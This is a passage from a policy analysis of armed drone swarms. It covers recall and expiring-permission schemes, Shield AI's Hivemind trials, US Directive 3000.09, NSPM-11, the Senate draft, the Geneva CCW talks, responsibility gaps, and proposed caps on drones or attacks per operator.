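These problems don't show up when an army tests one drone at a time. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats the whole kill chain, from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. This makes sense for a group of drones that share approvals, because the mistake may lie in the handover between two drones even if both work perfectly.

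The last orders received can also differ within a group. The operator might forbid attacks on the northern road but reach only 14 of the 20 drones, leaving the other six to continue under the old order. When they meet drones with the new one, the software needs a rule for which order applies. A cautious designer could let drones accept a prohibition from one another but require permission to come directly from the operator. But an enemy who faked a prohibition could then stop the whole group.

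A recall may also fail to reach every drone. If each drone has a 90 percent chance of receiving it, all 20 will receive it only 12 percent of the time, and on average two will miss it. Sending it three times would raise the chance of reaching them all to 98 percent if each attempt were independent, but two drones behind the same ridge would probably miss all three. The operator also can't be sure that a silent drone missed the recall, since it may have received the message but been unable to confirm it.

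An army can make each drone's permission to attack expire unless the operator renews it, so that stopping the drones doesn't depend on a recall order reaching them. If every drone needs a renewal each minute, the operator can stop all new attacks within a minute by sending nothing. Attacks already under way need a separate rule. Expiring permission is the most reliable way to halt a scattered group, but it also lets an enemy halt the group by jamming the renewals.

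### Shield AI's trial in Oklahoma

A relay can sometimes keep the operator in contact, so the drones don't have to fall back on old permissions. Defence Blog's *Shield AI tests autonomous swarm teaming in Oklahoma* (June 2026) describes a trial in which a V-BAT, a drone that takes off vertically, relayed messages between the ground station and several faster Hornets, made by the European company Destinus. The team loaded plans before launch and sent updates during the flight. Shield AI's Hivemind software changed the drones' paths and rearranged the formation without a person steering each aircraft.

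RBC-Ukraine went further, reporting that the software had reassigned targets among the drones without human involvement and that the relay had worked despite enemy jamming. It cited a Defence Blog article that discusses the value of drones redistributing tasks by themselves and of relays withstanding jamming, but doesn't report that either happened in Oklahoma.

In its own, more modest statement, Shield AI (2026) mentions the joint flight of the V-BAT and Hornets only briefly, as an earlier phase of its work with Destinus, and says nothing about reassigning targets. Most of the statement is about a later test in Segovia, Spain, in which a Hornet received new target information in flight and made its final manoeuvre on an operator's command. Shield AI's *Powered by Hivemind* describes this manoeuvre as a dive onto a target the operator had designated.

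The Spanish test therefore kept a person in the loop for the attack, but this requires a working link at the end of the flight, where jamming is often worst. Neither account of the test explains what the drone would have done if the command had not arrived. Shield AI plans to move the software to Destinus's Ruta strike drones in Ukraine, where some commands are likely to be lost.

### Should a drone finish an attack alone?

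The main argument for letting drones finish an attack is that jamming would otherwise defeat them. If 20 drones went home whenever they lost contact, an enemy could turn back the whole force with a few transmitters, and soldiers who depended on the attack might die. Shield AI similarly argues that autonomous systems must be able to act where command links are "degraded or denied". The company sells such systems, but Ukrainian experience shows that the problem is real.

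Breaking off an attack can also do harm. An armed drone that lands in a field may later kill a farmer who finds it, and one that flies home may endanger its own crew. A planner can reduce these risks by choosing empty ground for drones to come down on. This works less well in the last few seconds of a dive, when a drone that turns away may hit a house instead of its target.

The case against letting drones finish attacks after losing contact is that people sometimes change their minds for good reasons, and they need the link to call an attack off. Suppose an army approves 200 attacks and would later want to cancel one in 20 because something has changed. Suppose also that 31 percent of the drones lose contact after approval, the same share that jamming brought down in Jajcay's team. If every drone finishes alone, the army carries out about 59 attacks it still wants and three it would have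 cancelled. If every drone breaks off, it carries out none of the 62.

Some commanders would accept that exchange and others would not, depending on who might be in the three wrong vehicles. The calculation also assumes that losing contact is unrelated to the reasons for cancelling. That may be too optimistic, because during a long loss of contact the situation has more time to change and an order to cancel can't get through.

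The same calculation gives much less support for letting drones choose new targets. An approved attack has already passed a human check, whereas about 11 of every 12 vehicles that the village drones report are harmless. Better software could lower that share, but an army would need good evidence of this from places like the villages.

If a satellite fault cut off a whole fleet, every drone programmed to keep fighting without contact would do so, even though no commander had chosen that moment to give up supervision.

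Over the villages, a drone could reasonably finish its attack if it is five seconds from the lorry, has kept it in view since the operator approved the attack, and no houses are near. The lorry will travel only another 50 metres in that time. A drone that lost sight of its lorry two minutes ago should hold fire and fly to a safe point, even though an enemy with a jammer will then save some of its lorries.

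## Rules on human control and who answers for the outcome

An army mostly decides for itself whether to program its drones to hold fire when they lose sight of a lorry, though national policy and international law limit that choice in some ways. No major standard for armed drones, in force or proposed, sets a maximum number of machines per person. The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, for example, would let one soldier direct 20 armed drones if the drones met its other conditions. American civil aviation rules do set a maximum, so a photographer needs a waiver to fly two small drones at once over a wedding.

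### The American standard

Directive 3000.09 requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase has no agreed definition. According to Just Security, American diplomats said in 2016 that it was deliberately vague because the right level depends on where the weapon operates.

The American standard of appropriate human judgement over the use of force differs from meaningful human control mainly in how early the person's part can end. Suppose a commander studies the villages in the morning, decides that military vehicles there are lawful targets, and sends 20 unsupervised drones to find and attack them all afternoon. The commander has exercised judgement over the use of force, so the arrangement can meet the American standard if senior officials have reviewed the drones and consider that level of judgement appropriate.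 It fails Article 36's standard, which requires a person to consider each attack.

A flexible standard has some merit, because a ship's crew facing a salvo of missiles and an operator watching village traffic shouldn't have to follow the same procedure. But unless "appropriate" is defined, it is hard to show that a level of judgement is inappropriate until something has gone wrong, and an army that is short of operators will be tempted to label as appropriate whatever level they can provide.

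The Department of Defense attaches some firmer requirements to the phrase. The control station must make clear which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will. It must also report the system's status and give trained operators a clear way to switch functions on and off. Testers have to look for unexpected group behaviour, such as the back-and-forth swinging of Saffre and colleagues' two drones. The armed services must certify that operators are trained to exercise appropriate judgement.

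All of these checks could be done with one operator and one drone. A weapon that has passed its senior review needs another if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or the enemy's expected countermeasures change substantially, but that list doesn't include the number of weapons per operator. Commanders must use a weapon in a way that is consistent with its testing and its operators' training, so a careful commander would keep to the number tested. But the directive doesn't require anyone to state that number. Adding the number of weapons per operator to the list would take one line, and would stop an army from approving a drone for use with one operator per drone and then assigning 20 drones to one operator without another review.

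CSIS proposes fixing another weakness by treating the whole kill chain as a weapon system. People usually read the directive as a policy on drones and missiles, but the software that directs them may select the targets. Such software also allows one person to direct many machines. If reviewers examined each drone separately, they might find 20 drones that attack only the targets they are given, and overlook the program that assigns those targets.

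### A revision that was due in September

President Trump signed NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026, so the 90 days for revising the directive ran out on 3 September. Three months later the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, and nobody outside the Pentagon can say what it will change. The last revision, in 2023, lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24, but experts told Breaking Defense that it clarified the process without imposing major new limits.

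The White House memorandum calls for the directive to be reviewed every year and requires military AI to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor what a system does and what results, and correct it if necessary. This requirement is weaker than it sounds, because an operator could meet it by seeing that a drone has hit the wrong lorry and then recalling the fleet. CSIS also reads the memorandum as placing accountability at every level of command, but the sentence it cites concerns free speech, ideological bias and surveillance, and doesn't mention strikes.

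A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to the defence secretary to object to the hurry. Gallego warned that weaker reviews could lead to attacks on friendly troops and civilians, and that an enemy might manipulate a hastily fielded weapon to cause such an incident, so that the host country would restrict American bases or flights. This practical argument for careful testing should interest even an official who cares only about military power. Gallego asked six questions, including whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm, but did not ask how many weapons one operator would direct.

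Outsiders might struggle to judge the effect of a new directive even if they could read it. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the policy to specific weapons.

### The Senate's draft

Congress could write its own rules into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes the draft 2027 defence act that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but lists what a weapon needs to make such judgement possible. Operators would have to be able to supervise the weapon, intervene or stop it, and take manual control, and they would have to receive adequate monitoring data. The weapon would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The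 Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

These requirements are more specific than the directive's, but one person directing a large fleet could meet them on paper and fail in practice. The operator whose drones are over the villages may be able to take manual control of any drone, but can't properly supervise the other 19 while steering it. The draft would be more useful if it required operators to be able to do these things with the largest fleet they are allowed to direct.

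The House committee's less detailed version tells the Pentagon to update its directive with many of the same issues in mind, and leaves more of the decisions to the department. When Liang wrote in the summer, it was still uncertain whether the Senate's text would get through Congress. It was probably still unsettled in late November, since the Senate draft also called for a robotics command, and in a memo of 30 November the Pentagon was still planning for the possibility that Congress would pass no legislation for one.

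*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the new command should reach its first level of readiness by 1 October 2027, and that the armed services were to receive instructions on career fields for robotics by 4 December 2026. Those career fields may affect how many operators the services train, and therefore how many machines each operator directs. None of the memo's deadlines concerns a limit on machines per operator or a revised directive.

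### What Geneva agreed

International rules are moving more slowly. States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than 10 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Its review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. Jurist reports that the 128 member states told a group of government experts to "elaborate" an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. The states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding.

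The convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. Russia argued that the existing laws of war govern autonomous weapons, and that talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The United States preferred voluntary norms. According to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), the US proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, and European Union diplomats said that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules.

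Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. They argued that existing laws were not designed for automated targeting. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. France suggested a document with both binding and non-binding parts, and Germany backed an "international instrument" without insisting that it be binding. Some of the strongest supporters softened their position in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

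Russia is right that the laws of war apply. An army must take feasible precautions to protect civilians, whatever weapon it uses. But what is feasible for an operator depends on how many drones the army assigns them. With one drone, the operator can easily spend 25 seconds on each report. With 40, the army could argue that such a long look was not feasible, even though it created the shortage of operators. Existing law could deal with this if courts treated the staffing decision as one of the precautions. A written rule would make that much clearer, and commanders would know about it before the attack.

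The experts already have a working draft from 2025, which called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". This phrase combines the American term, "judgement", with the rival term, "control". Because the requirement varies with the context, states could sign the draft while disagreeing about whether one person may supervise 20 armed drones.

### The Red Cross's limits on time, area and scale

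Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects people can't adequately predict. For other autonomous weapons, it would restrict the types of target and the situations in which armies can use them, for example by keeping them away from civilians. It would also limit the duration, area and scale of their use, so that a person can exercise judgement and control over a specific attack. Before the Geneva conference it asked for binding rules within a year, Stanciuc reports, and afterwards it regretted the outcome.

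A limit on area can reduce an operator's work as much as a smaller fleet would. If the 20 drones may send attack requests from only half of the district, and vehicles are spread evenly across the whole district, the operator judges one report a minute instead of two. The average wait falls from 125 seconds to 18, the same as with 10 drones.

The effect of a limit on scale depends on whether it applies to each weapon or each operator. If a rule allows one attack an hour per drone, the operator of 20 drones may carry out 20 attacks an hour, and an army can raise the total by buying more drones. If the rule allows one attack an hour per operator, the number of drones makes no difference. A treaty that limited only what each weapon may do would therefore fail to address most of the problem with large fleets.

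| Standard | Status | What it requires of people | Machines per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | In force, revision overdue | Appropriate judgement over the use of force | No limit, and a change needs no new review by itself |
| NSPM-11 | In force | Ability to monitor AI and correct it | No limit |
| Senate committee's text | Draft | Supervision, intervention, manual control | No limit, but records could help to expose overload |
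| Laws of war | In force | Feasible precautions in each attack | No limit |
| Geneva instrument | Due by 2028, may not be binding | Undecided | Undecided |
| Red Cross proposal | Proposal | Judgement and control over a specific attack | No number, but limits on scale could act as one |

### Does a wrong strike leave nobody to blame?

If none of these rules prevents a wrong strike, somebody should at least answer for it. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines can create a "responsibility gap", and Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. For weapons it runs roughly like this:

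1. When an attack wrongly kills people, somebody ought to answer for it.
2. It is fair to blame a person only if they could have foreseen the harm and had enough control to prevent it.
3. When a machine selects the target, there may be no person who could have foreseen or prevented that attack.
4. The machine itself can't deserve blame or suffer punishment.
5. Therefore, some wrongful deaths leave nobody whom it is fair to blame.

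Suppose each village drone strikes the target it reports unless the operator opens the report within 30 seconds. Drone 7 reports a military lorry while the operator is studying another report. The operator doesn't open Drone 7's report in time, so it fires and kills three farmers.

The operator never saw the lorry, so it would be unfair to blame them for misjudging it. They may bear some blame if they accepted the shift knowing they couldn't keep up, or if they could have told all the drones to hold fire and didn't.

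The commander decided to let the drones strike whenever the operator didn't respond, in a district full of farm traffic. With 20 drones, that setting leads to about 30 strikes an hour that nobody has considered, and about 27 of them would hit harmless vehicles. The commander is to blame for the deaths of these three farmers, despite having no way to know that drone 7 would kill them, just as we blame a driver who speeds past a school every morning without knowing which child will step into the road.

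The designers' share of the blame depends on what they told the army. If they reported that 11 of every 12 vehicles flagged would be harmless, they gave the commander the most important fact. If they hid it, or never tested the software on farm traffic, they are partly to blame. The memorandum NSPM-11 seeks to ensure that no company can disable a military AI system, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. A company that later discovered the problem with farm lorries could warn the army, but the army would decide whether to keep using the software.

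The official who assigned 20 drones to one operator may never have heard of these villages. But if tests had shown that a quarter of the reports would expire unopened, that official had as much influence over the farmers' deaths as anyone, and perhaps more than the operator.

The third premise is therefore false in this case. Although nobody controlled the particular strike, several people controlled how often such strikes would happen and had the figures to foresee them. The argument is stronger when an army has tested its software honestly in many villages and staffed the control station well, and the software then makes a mistake that no test had suggested. There may be nobody to blame for that, as when a well-maintained gun misfires. The state can still owe the families compensation, because it is responsible for what its armed forces do.

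When several people share the blame, each can blame another. The commander can argue that headquarters supplied only one operator, and headquarters can answer that the commander didn't have to let the drones fire without approval. Both are partly right. Unless a rule assigns a named person to decide how many drones each operator directs, an investigation may find that everyone contributed a little and punish no one.

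### Does command responsibility cover it?

Many military lawyers would say that no new rule is needed, because commanders are already responsible for what their forces do. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander can be guilty if subordinates commit war crimes that the commander knew or should have known about and did not try to prevent or punish.

The doctrine fits the strike by drone 7 badly. The operator who didn't open a report in time has probably committed no crime, and a drone isn't a subordinate who can commit one. A prosecutor would have a better chance charging the commander directly, for ordering an attack that couldn't distinguish soldiers from farmers. The prosecutor would have to prove what the commander knew, which is easiest if someone had recorded the error rate in writing. This gives a careless army a reason not to measure it.

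Responsibility is also unclear when the facts change after an order. If the swarm in Just Security's example hunted the scattered tanks individually and broke the laws of war, it isn't clear whether or how the commander who approved the original attack would be responsible.

Command responsibility follows the chain of command. It may apply to the officer who ordered the mission, but it is unlikely to apply to the official who set the staffing level or the company that overstated how many drones one person could handle. It is a sound basis for holding a commander responsible for knowingly sending out a badly supervised fleet, but it doesn't show that the law covers everyone whose choices made the supervision bad.

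### Why the operator may take the blame

Longo's worry about the "moral crumple zone" applies especially to large fleets. CSIS estimates that three to six people now work on a mission in which one small Ukrainian or Russian attack drone hits its target, including a pilot, someone who watches the sensors and a commander who decides to attack. If software lets one operator do most of this for 20 drones, less labor is needed, but fewer people are there to notice a mistake or share the blame for it.

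The Senate committee's wording could add to the problem. The committee wants "commanders and operators" to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", which leaves out designers and officials who decide on staffing. The target records that the draft requires could also mislead an investigator. They would show that drone 7 classified the lorry as military and why, and perhaps that the operator didn't object. But unless the system also recorded the operator's other work, nobody could tell whether the operator was asleep or judging another lorry.

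A rule could let operators hand back drones, or switch the fleet to holding fire, without a penalty. Supervisors could check whether operators felt free to do this by counting how often they did. If nobody had done either in six months of busy shifts, the most likely explanation would be that they were afraid to.

### A limit on drones per operator

The simplest rule would set a maximum number of armed drones per operator. Everyone would understand it, but the right number varies enormously. Suppose an army wants its operators to be busy no more than 70 percent of the time, with the full 25 seconds for each report:

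| Operator's work | Most drones allowed |
|---|---|
| Judging reports and looking after the drones | 3 |
| Judging reports only | 16 |
| Judging reports only, with twice as many reports | 8 |
| Judging reports only, over an empty sea with one report per drone every 10 hours | 1,008 |

The last figure is unrealistic, because other limits would apply long before an operator had 1,008 drones. Even so, a single legal maximum would be either far too high for the villages or needlessly low for the sea.

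A better rule would require the army to set a maximum number of drones per operator for each type of mission, based on tests with planted mistakes, and to name an officer who must approve any larger number. The control station could compare the actual rate of reports with the rate in the test. On a market day, when reports double, it would alert the commander to withdraw drones or add an operator. The directive already requires officials to verify that operators can exercise appropriate judgement before a weapon enters service, so this rule would mostly add a numerical limit to a test that should happen anyway.

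The rule should count people as operators only while they are judging reports. Otherwise, an army could double its permitted fleet by listing a supervisor who rarely looks at the reports as a second operator.

### A limit on attacks

Capping the number of attacks per operator would limit the harm done by hurried approvals. In the earlier example, an operator who spent only 10 seconds on each report wrongly approved 11 strikes an hour. With 10 correct approvals, the total was 21. A cap of 12 attacks an hour would prevent nine strikes, regardless of whether they were correct. If right and wrong approvals came in random order, about six of the remaining 12 strikes would still hit harmless vehicles, and the army would lose about four of its 10 correct attacks.

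The limit is more useful as a warning. An operator who reaches it halfway through the hour is either facing an unusual number of enemies or approving too much, and a commander should find out which before allowing more. It therefore makes sense to set the limit slightly above the number of real targets the army expects, and to let a second person raise it after reviewing recent approvals.

A minimum time for each decision would be easier to program but less useful. If the software blocked approval for the first 25 seconds, a tired operator could wait for the button to light up without studying the lorry.

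### What to record, and who could check it

A useful log would record when each report arrived, when the operator opened it, the pictures on the screen, the decision, and how many other reports were waiting. It would also name the people who chose the number of drones and the rule for what happens when the operator doesn't respond. An investigator could then calculate how many reports expired unopened and how long the operator spent on each. In the case of drone 7, the log would give an investigator reason to examine the staffing and the settings as well as the operator.

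The Pentagon office that oversees operational testing would be an obvious choice to check such logs. The Senate draft would already make it responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected against a capable enemy, but Liang notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. The collection of near misses could also help if it recorded how many machines each operator was directing at the time, since overload would probably appear in those records before it killed anyone.

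Foreign governments would find it much harder to verify a limit on how many machines one operator may direct. An inspector who counts 200 drones and 10 control stations can't tell whether each station directs 20 drones or one directs them all, and a software update could change the arrangement overnight. The inspector would need the logs to find out, and armies have good reasons to keep those secret, since they reveal tactics and weaknesses.

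An army could reduce the conflict by giving an outside body a digital fingerprint of each day's log, a short code calculated from the whole file. The code reveals nothing about the log's contents, but it no longer matches if anyone alters them. After a disputed strike, the army could show investigators the relevant log, and they could confirm that nobody had edited it since the fingerprint was made. The fingerprint can't prove that the log was truthful or complete at that point, so investigators would still have to compare the log with wreckage, witness accounts and satellite pictures. The army would also have to agree to hand over the log.
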